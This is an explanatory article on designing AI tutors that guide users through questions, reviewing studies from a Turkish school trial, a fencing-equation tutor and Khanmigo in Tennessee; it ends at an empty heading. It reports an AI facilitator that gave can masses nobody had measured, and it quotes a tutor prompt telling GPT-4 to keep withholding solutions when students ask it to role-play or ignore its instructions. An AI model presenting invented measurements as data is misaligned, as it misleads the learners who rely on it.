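# Designing AI assistants for joint inquiry rather than delivering answers

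## What it means for an assistant to inquire with the user

In joint inquiry, an AI assistant asks questions, gives hints, suggests tests and presents evidence, while the user does part of the reasoning and reaches the conclusion. Most AI assistants are answer-giving, which means they respond to a request with a finished answer or recommendation. But schools, companies and researchers have built some for joint inquiry.

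The best-known relative of joint inquiry is Socratic tutoring, in which a teacher asks guiding questions until the learner finds and corrects the answer. Joint inquiry also applies outside the classroom, such as when a patient wonders whether a symptom matters or a reader weighs a news story. Experiments can test whether it preserves people's own judgment and how much time, accuracy and patience they lose by it. The results differ a good deal from one design to another.

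Suppose someone's nine-year-old washing machine has stopped draining, and they ask an assistant whether to repair it or buy a new one. An answer-giving assistant might reply that such machines last about ten years, that a repair could cost a third of the price of a new one, and that replacement is the better choice. That may well be right, but it leaves the person little to do except accept or reject the advice. An assistant that inquires with the user can make six moves.

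| Move | In the washing-machine case | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing context | Does the pump hum when the machine should be draining? Has a repairer named a price? | Listen, look and report |
| Give a hint | Many machines have a filter behind a small flap near the floor | Work out that a blocked filter could explain the fault |
| Propose a check | Clean the filter, then run a drain cycle | Do it and interpret the result |
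| Name an open question | Nobody knows yet whether the fault is a blockage or a dead pump, and the two cost very different sums | Decide whether to find out before spending money |
| Set out evidence on both sides | A new pump costs far less than a new machine, but at nine years the other parts are old too | Weigh one against the other |
| Ask a guiding question | What would two more years of use be worth to you? | Put a figure on it and draw the conclusion |

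An assistant can ask questions without inquiring with the user. If it asks for a budget and a preferred brand and then announces which machine to buy, it has collected context for a better answer, but the user has reasoned no more than before. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) distinguishes clarifying questions of this sort from questions that the user did not know to ask. For example, a user may know that they are missing the repair price but never have heard of the filter. When Kaur and colleagues sorted existing systems by the kinds of ignorance they can address, only tools for clarification and sensemaking (gathering scattered information and organising it into an account one can act on) earned even partial credit for raising what users had not noticed was missing. This is a position paper and does not test its argument on users. It also warns that an assistant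 that raises every conceivable gap can overwhelm people or send them in the wrong direction.

The historian Cohen (2026), in *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, calls today's chatbots "answer-machines" that occasionally ask a question but are designed for "the A side of Q&A". One of Cohen's suggestions is a research tool that scans the literature on a subject and reports what nobody has studied, which would apply the move of naming an open question on a large scale. Users can also start an inquiry themselves with an ordinary chatbot. *AI as a Sparring Partner* (2026) lists prompts for someone who already has a solution in mind, such as asking for the arguments against it or telling the system to "convince me that I am wrong". The main reason to build such moves into the assistant is that some users would not think to ask for them.

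### Withholding, delaying, or answering with questions

Designers must also decide whether the assistant should withhold the answer, delay it until the user has tried, or give it together with questions. These designs divide the work between user and assistant differently and fail in different ways, although people often treat them as the same.

Withholding means that the assistant never states the answer, even when it could. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support people's control over their own thinking and choices, includes scenarios in which a user poses a problem with a definite answer and asks for guidance towards it. The instructions for writing these scenarios call for details that encourage the model to give the answer away. Users may also press for the answer, as in *Embodied inquiry with AI as facilitator* (2026), which describes a science exercise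 in which an AI facilitator was supposed to have students predict, measure and only then conclude. When one pair measured before predicting, the AI pointed this out and restored the order. Another pair pressed it to "just tell us" which of two cans weighed more, and it gave masses of 384 and 349 grams that nobody had measured. The students then reported 355 and 341 grams. The study was small and exploratory, and its transcripts are the AI's own renderings of the conversations, so the details may be inaccurate.

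Withholding answers can also work well. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), students investigated climate change with an assistant configured to question them. Their decision-making improved more than that of students who did the same inquiry without AI, and none of the 90 AI-assisted students crossed the researchers' threshold for over-reliance. However, these students were also briefed to verify what the AI told them, and no group used an ordinary answer-giving assistant, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the questioning.

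An assistant can delay its answer until the user has attempted the task. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, tested this with 97 students in an online graduate course on data manipulation. The students wrote hints for somebody else's faulty program. Some worked alone, some could open a hint by GPT-4 at any time, and some wrote their own hint first, then saw GPT-4's and revised. About 45% of the hints from students working alone identified none of the mistakes, compared with 25% with help on demand and 12.5% with delayed help. Delayed help produced significantly better hints than working alone, but not significantly better ones than help on demand. Students with delayed help took a median of 28 minutes in the first week, compared with 11 or 12 for the other groups, but only two or three minutes longer than the others in the second.

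GPT-4 still influenced the students who had tried first. Around 39% of the delayed group made revisions that worsened their hint in some way, such as by giving away the full solution. Most students with either kind of help also missed a trivial rounding mistake that GPT-4 had missed.

Delaying the assistant's help also works only when users have enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read documents of varying trustworthiness and write an essay defending a decision. A chatbot was available during the first third of the task, throughout, during the last third, or never. People who started without the chatbot wrote better essays when they had thirty minutes, but those who had it from the start did better when they had only ten. The thirty-minute benefit extended to people who never had the chatbot,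 which suggests that it came from starting alone rather than from getting the chatbot late.

An assistant can give its answer together with questions, for example by saying that the filter is probably blocked and asking what the user would expect to see if the pump had failed instead. One variety is the provocation, a short critical comment beside AI output that names a risk, a gap or an alternative. This approach suits people in a hurry, and every user gets an answer. Its drawback is that users see the answer while they are still deciding what to think.

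### Why leave the conclusion to the user

Many questions do not need joint inquiry, and someone who asks for a shop's opening hours should simply get them. The case for joint inquiry is stronger when the user knows things the assistant does not, or will later have to manage without the assistant. Students who practise with an unrestricted chatbot, for example, can end up learning less. The case is also stronger when the assistant may be wrong, because someone has to notice the error.

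Noticing begins with recognising that one does not know, and a ready answer seems to interfere with that recognition. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. They randomly assigned participants to answer with or without access to the model's advice. Blank replies and admissions of ignorance counted as "I don't know", while hesitant guesses counted as answers.

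The first experiment used the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments showed recorded answers from it. In three experiments, some participants also gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | People | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
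|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded advice on request | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: the same, with confidence ratings | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: payment reminder at every question | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: advice appears unasked | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
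| | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment, without money at stake, people on their own answered about 65% of the questions and got 27% of them right, while people who saw the advice answered 99% and got 7% right. Besides filling gaps, the advice must have led some people to give up answers they knew or could have reached. Confidence was also higher with the advice. In the second experiment, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

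Putting money at stake helped a little. Participants who could lose money asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and overrode it more, so they can evidently use their own judgment when they have a reason to. Access to AI lowered people's readiness to say "I don't know" by about as much with money at stake as without, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that it would blunt the effect of the stakes on that readiness.

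It is unclear how far these findings generalize, because the questions were trivial, the sums tiny and the advice bad by design. If an assistant is usually right, it would mostly be sensible for people to say "I don't know" less often when using it, and nobody has yet tested whether their readiness to say it would fall as steeply. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash already got most of these film questions right. None of the five experiments included an assistant that asked questions or proposed checks, so they establish a problem that joint inquiry is meant to solve, but not whether it solves it.

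Another reason for joint inquiry, which would hold even if the assistant were never wrong, is that users sometimes need to understand an answer as well as have it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' push to solve famous problems, in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing results could work against that goal. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury". He argued that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and that nobody mourns the skill of finding longitude now that satellites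 do it. His point about longitude is fair, but it has less force for a student, whose purpose is to understand, or for anyone who must answer for a decision.

### How to tell whether it works

Assisted performance is how well people do with the assistant, and unassisted performance is how well they do once it is gone. One can improve without the other, so we can't conclude that a tutor teaches just because it raises homework marks. Singh and colleagues measured assisted performance by the quality of the hints and unassisted performance by a test at the end of the course.

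Overreliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong and one could have known better. A participant who didn't know the turtle's colour and copied a wrong answer should have declined to answer, but only a participant who would otherwise have got it right overrelied in the strict sense. Confidence is informative mainly when compared with accuracy. In the second film experiment, people without AI or stakes rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 and got 28% right, while people with AI rated it at 76 and got 10% right. Asking people how well they reasoned is no substitute for testing them. Zhi and colleagues found that participants' assessments of their own critical thinking barely varied between conditions, although their essays did.

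An assistant that asks questions is most likely to do worse than one that gives answers on time, satisfaction and take-up. Satisfaction is what users report about the experience. Take-up is how often people use a tool that is available to them, and it can differ widely between settings. In a film quiz, participants who could ask for advice did so on about five out of six questions, whereas a fifth of the students who could open a hint from GPT-4 never did.

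A fair comparison on any of these measures usually requires assigning assistants to students at random. If students choose, the keen ones may pick the demanding tutor, and their better marks are then weak evidence that the tutor helped. Random assignment makes the groups about equal in keenness, ability and everything else, at least when they are large.

Tests use different scales, so researchers often express the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On the final test in the hint-writing course, students with delayed help averaged 5.67 points out of 10 and students with help on demand averaged 4.75, a difference of 0.92 points. The SD within these groups was about 1.73 points, so the effect was 0.92 divided by 1.73, or 0.53 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with delayed help would outscore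 about 70% of the students with help on demand.

That would be a large effect for a small change in an assignment, and there are good reasons not to believe it yet. The comparison is between groups of only 15 and 20 students. If the designs made no difference, gaps as large as those among the three groups would still occur about 18% of the time. Also, 35 of the 97 students never took the test because a printing mistake in the syllabus made it look optional, so the groups that Singh and colleagues compared were not quite the ones formed by random assignment.

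## Tutors that withhold the answer: two experiments in mathematics

Mathematics suits experiments on joint inquiry because its problems usually have a definite answer that a tutor can withhold, and a test can later show whether students can find such answers alone. Two mathematics experiments were much larger than the hint-writing one. In a Turkish high school, an ordinary chatbot left students worse at solving problems by themselves. A tutor that withheld the answer avoided that harm, but its students learned no more than students with a textbook. In an online experiment, American adults who corrected their mistakes with a questioning tutor did somewhat better on a test than those who read explanations, but took nearly twice as long.

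### A chatbot and a hint-giving tutor in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the school trial, which ran in the autumn of 2023 with nearly a thousand students. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Both AI tools in the trial ran on GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model but was much worse at mathematics than the models of 2026.

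Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards final grades. The classes differed only in the help available during practice. Some had their textbook and notes, some had a plain GPT-4 chat window, and some had a version of GPT-4 set up to give hints. The researchers assigned whole classes, but the school had already placed students in classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

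*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reproduces the two prompts for the problem of finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot's prompt, a few sentences long, contains the problem, an instruction for GPT-4 to tutor the student through it, and the sentence "Please follow the student's instructions carefully". A student who asked for the answer would therefore typically get a full solution.

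The much longer prompt for the hint-giving version instructed GPT-4 to ask what the student had done so far and where they were stuck, and to give no help until the student had answered. GPT-4 then had to start with as little information as possible and add more only if the student still struggled. A hint could include the next step but never the full solution, even if the student asked GPT-4 to play a role or ignore its instructions. If a student offered an answer, GPT-4 had to say whether it was right.

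Teachers at the school also supplied notes on every problem. For this one, the teachers gave the correct line, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps to reach it: find the slope of the original line (2/3), recall that parallel lines have equal slopes, write the equation through the given point and simplify. They suggested opening with a question about the slopes of parallel lines and warned that some students would take the slope to be 2, the number in front of x.

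The hint-giving version had the correct answers but withheld them, whereas the plain chatbot had to work them out. When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. The comparison between the two tools therefore combines the effects of withholding answers and having correct ones.

| Help during practice | Practice score, with help | Exam score, without help |
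|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain GPT-4 chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving GPT-4 | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with the textbook group, students using the plain GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher in practice, and those using the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, a loss of about 0.2 SD. These figures adjust for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers and graders, among other things. In a simpler, preregistered comparison without those adjustments, the exam loss was 3.5 points instead of 5.4.

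The group given hints did about as well on the exam as the textbook group. The study had enough students that the margin of error all but rules out a gain of more than about two points out of a hundred. Students who scored 64.5% with hints scored half that on closely matched problems later in the same session. The hints could include the next step, so students probably still relied on them for much of the work.

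### Wrong answers or copied ones

Bastani and colleagues think the plain chatbot harmed students mainly by sparing them the effort of solving the problems, rather than by teaching them mistakes. On practice problems where GPT-4 tended to use a wrong method, students who relied on it got lower marks, but the researchers found no sign of additional harm on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as wrong methods did. High-school students should be able to catch arithmetic errors, so they were probably copying solutions without following the reasoning.

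The chat logs fit this explanation. About 31% of students' opening messages to the plain chatbot asked for the answer, and many others just repeated the question. By the fourth session, students using the hint-giving version most often opened with an attempted answer. They also exchanged more messages with it and spent about two minutes longer on it per session.

If copying caused the harm, a more accurate chatbot would cause it too. This matters because current models would get nearly all of these problems right. The data do not settle whether copying was the cause. For problems on which GPT-4 never made an error, the same analysis estimates an exam loss of 3.5 points, but the margin of error includes zero.

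*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) offers some support for the copying explanation. In one experiment, participants who said they had used an AI assistant to get answers directly later solved fewer problems and skipped more when working without it than those who had asked for hints or clarifications. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who sought answers may have been less able or less interested to begin with, but that would not easily explain why they also did worse than they had on a test beforehand.

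But an unrestricted chatbot does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. A random half of the lab groups could use AI tools, including a ready-to-use ChatGPT account. On a test without AI a week later, students in those groups scored 3.9 percentage points (0.21 SD) higher than the others. They had used ChatGPT mostly to explain concepts, and only 9% of users had relied on it mainly to do the work for them. In the Turkish classes, students usually asked the plain chatbot for the answer.

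Withholding the answer may therefore matter most for students who would otherwise ask for it straight away. Its effect also depends on students having no easy way to get the answer elsewhere. A teacher and a staff member watched the Turkish classes to make sure nobody opened another website, but a student at home who tires of the questions can switch from a commercial study mode to an ordinary chat.

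Students who had used the plain chatbot did worse on the exam than the textbook group but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used the hint-giving version thought they had done better than the textbook group, but they had not. When asked how many minutes of the exam they would give up in return for AI help, the plain-chatbot group offered about two minutes more than the textbook group, and the hint-giving group offered almost four more.

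### Four kinds of feedback after an error

The Turkish trial leaves open whether a tutor that withholds the answer can do better than ordinary study materials. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, November 2026) reports some evidence that it can. The researchers taught 400 American adults to write equations for fencing problems. To find people who could not already do this, they first asked volunteers to write an equation for a farmer using 200 feet of fencing to enclose a rectangle beside a river, with no fence needed on the river side. Anyone who wrote a correct equation, such as x + 2y = 200, did not continue. The others went on to three practice problems, about a fence with a gate, a fence with internal dividers, and a fence made of materials at different prices.

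Everyone had to sketch the situation and submit an equation before receiving any help. What came next depended on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned them:

- One group saw whether the equation was right, and the correct equation.
- Another also saw a standard explanation and a labelled diagram, the same for everybody.
- A third saw all of that and, after an error, two or three sentences that a language model wrote about that particular error.
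- The last group entered a chat with a Socratic tutor.

The tutor ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. It had the problem, the correct equation and the standard explanation, along with instructions to withhold the answer and guide the participant with scaffolded questions. Scaffolding is temporary help that breaks a task into steps the learner can manage. The tutor kept its replies to a few sentences and could show the diagram if someone seemed unable to picture the fence. If the participant had not produced a correct equation after six replies, the tutor gave the equation and explained it. The chat ended after at most eight replies.

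An ordinary computer program, rather than Gemini, controlled when to stop withholding the answer. It checked each equation, counted the replies and chose which instructions to send to the model: keep asking, give the answer, or congratulate the participant and briefly explain why the equation works. This makes the rule much harder for a participant to get around by arguing than one the model has to apply itself during the conversation.

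### The dog-daycare fence

In the gate problem, a dog daycare used 500 feet of fencing to enclose a rectangular play yard. One of the sides of length x had a 10-foot gate, which needed no fence. A complete rectangle would take 2x + 2y feet of fencing, and the gate reduces that by 10, so the answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

One participant submitted x + 2y = 500, which leaves out one side. The participant may have carried this over from the river problem, where that form is correct. The tutor set the gate aside and asked for the perimeter of an ordinary rectangle with sides x and y. The participant wrote 2x + 2y = 500, which includes all four sides, and then had only the gate left to account for.

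The tutor confirmed this and asked how a 10-foot gate would change the total amount of fencing. The participant went straight back to x + 2y = 500, but this time explained, "we don't need that side so I removed one x". The original equation could have come from a careless reading or a wrong idea about perimeters, but the explanation showed that the participant was treating the gate as though it took up the whole side.

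So the tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or just ten feet of it, and how to write that side's length with only the opening removed. The participant replied 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The tutor confirmed the answer and explained it in a sentence, and then the diagram appeared.

The participant wrote every equation in this exchange, but the tutor chose the steps and their order, and its last question came close to naming the mistake. The test, which included a problem about a farm with two gates on different sides, would show whether the participant could now choose the steps without a tutor.

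### Results of the fencing experiment

Participants made 206 errors and, with the tutor's questions, reached the correct equation after 131 of them (64%). Of the 91 people in the tutoring group who made at least one error, 89% corrected at least one this way. Immediately after the session and a short questionnaire, everyone took a five-question test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems. Another had a missing side, as in the river problem, and the last combined a missing side, a gate and different prices.

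| Feedback | Three practised skills | Missing side | Combined problem | Minutes of practice | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Standard and personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 | 2.5 |

On the practised skills, the tutoring group scored 9 percentage points higher than the average of the two groups that read explanations, a difference of 0.24 SD (p = .048). There was no reliable difference on the other two questions. Personalised explanations did no better than the standard explanation, and explaining the answer was not reliably better than just showing it.

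The tutoring group also found the session 0.39 SD less frustrating and rated the effort and emotional strain it required 0.38 SD lower, even though the tutor withheld the answer and the session took nearly twice as long. The difference in effort and strain was largest among people who had done worst at the start. But the tutor's prompt also called for warmth and encouragement, while the other groups were told whether they were right and given a text to read. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that the friendly tone may account for some of the tutoring group's better ratings.

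Participants again overrated help that felt useful. People who read explanations rated the feedback as more effective than did people who saw only the correct answer, but their scores were not reliably higher. The tutoring group felt better prepared than the explanation groups by 0.52 SD. Its advantage in scores was about half as large on the practised skills, and it had no advantage on the rest of the test.

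### How much the gain is worth

The p-value of .048 is just under the conventional threshold of .05. If tutoring made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty. The margin of error runs from practically zero to almost half an SD. The test also had three parts, which gave three chances for a lucky result, and only one part came out in the tutor's favour. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the comparison group. The tutoring group was 12 points ahead of the people who read personalised explanations, but only 6 points ahead of those who read the standard one.

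Before collecting any data, Asher and colleagues predicted that tutoring would bring no learning benefit and would feel more demanding, so they are unlikely to have looked for ways to favor the tutor. But they had sensible reasons for their prediction, chiefly that practice with simple feedback already works well, and one borderline result should not overturn it entirely.

The more serious problem is that the tutoring group had about six more minutes to think about fences. The other groups could have done two or three more practice problems in that time, and we don't know whether those would have helped just as much. Contractor and Reyes fixed the length of their study session because, if one group studies for longer, nobody can tell how much of its gain comes from the tool and how much from the extra study. In the Turkish school, where every group practised within the same lesson, hints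 brought no gain over the textbook. We would expect this if time explained the difference between the two trials' results, but the trials differ in too many other ways to prove that it does.

An immediate test is also weak evidence of what people retain. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the benefit of AI access was 7.2 percentage points on the same day and 3.9 a week later. Nobody has tested the fencing participants again. The Turkish exams also came directly after practice, so it is unknown whether the plain chatbot's harm lasted.

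The model cost about 12 US cents per participant, so the gain is cheap if it is real. The larger demand is on the learner's time, which a school would have to take from something else.

### The mastery account and what would refute it

Asher and colleagues attribute their result to what they call mastery experiences. A learner attempts a problem of suitable difficulty and makes an error, which reveals a gap in their understanding. They receive help with that gap and try again until they succeed. On this account, the success matters as much as the help, because people learn from it that they can overcome a difficulty, whereas they take an unresolved error as a sign that they lack ability. In this experiment, only the tutoring group returned to a problem after getting it wrong. That would explain why its members enjoyed the session more, and why a well-targeted explanation of the error did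 not have the same effect.

The researchers looked for supporting evidence within the tutoring group. Among people with the same number of correct first attempts, each error that ended in a correct equation was associated with a score 0.41 SD higher on the test of practised skills and with 0.43 SD less frustration. But people who can correct an error after a few questions may simply be quicker learners, in which case the correlation would look much the same even if success during the session had no effect.

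Better tests would vary the parts of the loop separately. For example, one group could work with the tutor while another spent the same amount of time on extra problems with simple feedback. If the account is right, learners with many gaps should still gain more from the tutor, and equal gains from the extra problems would count against the account. The gain from the tutor should also be largest on problems that are too hard to solve alone but manageable with smaller questions. A similar gain on easy problems, or among people too far behind to answer even the smaller questions, would suggest another cause, such as the encouraging tone. In the fencing experiment, the gain in scores did not reliably depend on people's starting performance, but everyone had failed the screening question, so there was little range in which to see a pattern.

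An experiment might also find that people learned as much from a program that only displayed "wrong, try again", or from smaller questions that a teacher had written in advance for common errors. The account would still hold, but the AI would be unnecessary, because the benefit would come from correcting one's own mistakes rather than from the conversation.

Contractor and Reyes's experiment is evidence against the broad claim by Asher and colleagues that any tutor which lets students seek help before making an attempt should undermine learning. The undergraduates in the experiment could ask ChatGPT anything before they started writing, and they learned more than those without it. But they were reading about a new subject rather than practising a procedure, so the claim may hold for problem-solving and fail elsewhere.

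### Stepping in or waiting to be asked

Asher and colleagues conclude from their results that AI tutors should step in when students struggle. The usual alternative is a chat window beside the exercise that waits for students to ask, such as Khanmigo, which students in a Tennessee trial seldom used. The argument for stepping in is that the people who most need help are often the least able to recognise that they need it or to put it into words. However, the fencing experiment did not compare the two arrangements, because all four groups received feedback automatically after every attempt.

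An older experiment did make the comparison, and students improved more when the program waited for them to ask for a hint. In *Hints* (Razzaq and Heffernan, 2010), 72 eighth-graders practised algebra with a tutoring program that contained pre-written hints. On one topic the program showed a hint after every error, and on another it showed one only when the student clicked a button. Scores rose by about 14 percentage points with hints on request and by 4 with automatic hints, an effect of 0.35 SD. The advantage came from students who asked for many hints, while those who asked for few did about equally well either way.

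This experiment lasted a single class period, the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.74 SD given the margin of error, and the students were used to asking for hints. The automatic hints were also messages to read, the last of which in each series gave the answer, whereas the fencing tutor asked questions that the participant had to respond to before the conversation could go on. The fencing tutor's timing may have worked only because its questions required a response.

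Newer comparisons have found no clearly better design. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026) gave 117 adults calculus problems to solve on paper, with help from a tutor based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The first group's tutor saw only what they typed. The second group's tutor could also see their page through a phone camera when they asked for help, and the third group's tutor watched the page as they worked and could comment unprompted. Test scores afterwards did not differ detectably. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with little prior knowledge did better with the tutor that commented unprompted, but the groups were so small that only a large difference would have shown clearly.

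*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) reports a similar result for human tutors. A cutoff determined whether tutors approached students or waited for them, and students near it progressed about equally either way. Being approached seemed to help students more the further they were below the cutoff, though this pattern too could be due to chance. Together with the older result about students who asked for many hints, this suggests a tutor that leaves capable help-seekers alone and approaches students who struggle without asking for help. None of these experiments tested such a tutor.

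In the calculus experiment, participants who received unprompted help rated it as supportive, and about a third wanted it more often. But Kotalwar and colleagues found that the tutor's unprompted messages more often pointed out errors and gave directive hints. Finding errors is part of the reasoning, and a tutor that monitors every line can easily do that part for the student even while withholding the answer.

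## Khanmigo: a questioning tutor that students seldom used

Khanmigo is the AI tutor on Khan Academy, a website of free lessons and exercises. It entered American schools in 2023, running on GPT-4, and became one of the best-known tutors that withhold answers. Unlike the fencing tutor, Khanmigo waited for students to ask for help. In a two-year trial in Tennessee, nearly every student tried it, but after most of their mistakes they did not write to it.

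For most of that trial, Khanmigo was a text chat that students opened by clicking an icon beside the exercise. It gave hints, guiding questions and suggested steps for the problem on the screen, but not answers. Students who did not know what to write could click a ready-made request, such as one for help solving the problem one question at a time. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) paraphrases an exchange in which a student had entered 48. Khanmigo asked how the student got it, and the student replied that it was 6 × 8. Khanmigo then said this was the area of a rectangle and asked what the student would do next for a triangle.

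### The Tennessee trial

Oreopoulos and Low ran the trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County in the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available. Khan Academy gave each student exercises at their level, based on their latest score on MAP, a test the district gives three times a year.

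The other grades continued with their usual small-group teaching, worksheets or practice software without an AI tutor. Only four of the 18 schools used no software in these sessions. The trial therefore compares the combination of Khan Academy and Khanmigo with the mix of help that struggling students would otherwise have had.

Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, and those still in the remedial sessions in the second year practised for about 45. The timetable allowed more than two hours, but assemblies, tests and absences took up many sessions. This was still a lot of practice for educational software, which students often barely use when it is optional.

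Over the two years, students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year on the MAP test than students in the other grades. The extra gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more. A gain of 0.08 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The second-year result just reaches statistical significance, the two-year result just misses it, and the difference between the years could be due to chance.

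MAP scores also determined which exercises students got, so the practice may have suited that test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's own annual test, which has no link to Khan Academy.

These averages include students who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions and so stopped using Khan Academy there. Excluding them would have biased the comparison, because the students whom the programme helped most would have been the most likely to be left out. But including them dilutes the effect. In the second year, students in the chosen grades spent only about 60% of their terms in the sessions, so Oreopoulos and Low scaled the effect up accordingly and got 0.14 SD for a full year's participation. This assumes that the programme did nothing more for students after they left, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some benefit.

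Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy and had no part in designing the trial, considers 0.14 the more important number. He argues in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that it is impressive because most of the comparison classes were using rival software. That is a fair point about the comparison, but Khan describes the figure as the result of isolating the students who stayed in the sessions all year, which Oreopoulos and Low took care not to do. The 0.14 is the second-year result of 0.08 expressed in different units, with a correspondingly wider margin of error, so it adds no new evidence that the programme works.

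### What students wrote to the tutor

In the data from the second year, Oreopoulos and Low could match messages to Khanmigo with the exercises that 563 students were doing at the time. They divided the records into exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. They counted clicks on ready-made requests as messages.

Of these students, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The figure for all sessions was 14%, so making a mistake hardly increased the chance that a student would write. About a tenth of students, however, wrote in at least half of their sessions with a mistake. When students wrote after making a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

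| Kind of message | Share | Example, as paraphrased by Oreopoulos and Low |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% | Two numbers, when asked for the sides of a rectangle |
| Click on a ready-made request | 24.2% | Help with checking an answer |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | What does "perpendicular" mean? |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
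| Unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% | Request for an essay on the history of pizza |

The 14.5% figure looks worse than it is. When a tutor asks for the sides of a rectangle, a student who is thinking hard and one who is guessing will both reply with two numbers, and Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that they cannot tell these students apart. The participant in the dog-daycare problem also replied mostly with equations and was clearly reasoning. The infrequency of students' messages is stronger evidence of a problem than their short length.

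### Practice or tutoring?

The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from Khanmigo. The chosen grades got Khan Academy's exercises, individual placement and the AI tutor together, and the other grades got none of them. To isolate the tutor's effect, the trial would have needed a third set of classes that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off.

Oreopoulos and Low think, on indirect evidence, that the practice accounts for most of the gain. In the trial, the gain was about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. In earlier research on Khan Academy without AI, it was 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms where students mastered skills most efficiently through practice. Ordinary practice could therefore explain the whole result. But the margin of error around the trial's figure runs from about zero to 0.015, so the tutor may also have contributed.

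Among the students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills per week improved more on the test. The number of chats made no difference once the researchers adjusted for skills mastered. This is weaker evidence that chatting didn't help than it seems, because the adjustment would hide any benefit that came from Khanmigo helping students master skills.

The best reason to credit the practice rather than the tutor is that students used the tutor so little. But low use does not justify the conclusion in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) that the tutor "didn't add anything". The tutor may have helped the minority who used it often, and the trial would not have detected a small benefit.

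### Why students did not ask

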